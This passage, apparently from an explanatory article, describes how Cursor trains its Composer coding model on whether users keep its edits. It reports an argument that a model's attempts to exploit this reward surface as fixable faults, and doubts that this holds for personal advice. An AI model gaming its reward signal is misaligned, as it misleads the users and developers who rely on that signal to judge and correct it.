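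For Composer, Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the user's code, which is more informative than a click made at first sight. Jackson and colleagues argue that people with real work to do are hard to fool, so each attempt by the model to exploit the reward soon shows up as a fault that the company can fix. That is plausible for code, which programmers can run and inspect, but much less so for personal advice. Users now react to most edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that when models take on longer jobs and work in the background for several hours, users will react less often, but to a finished result.
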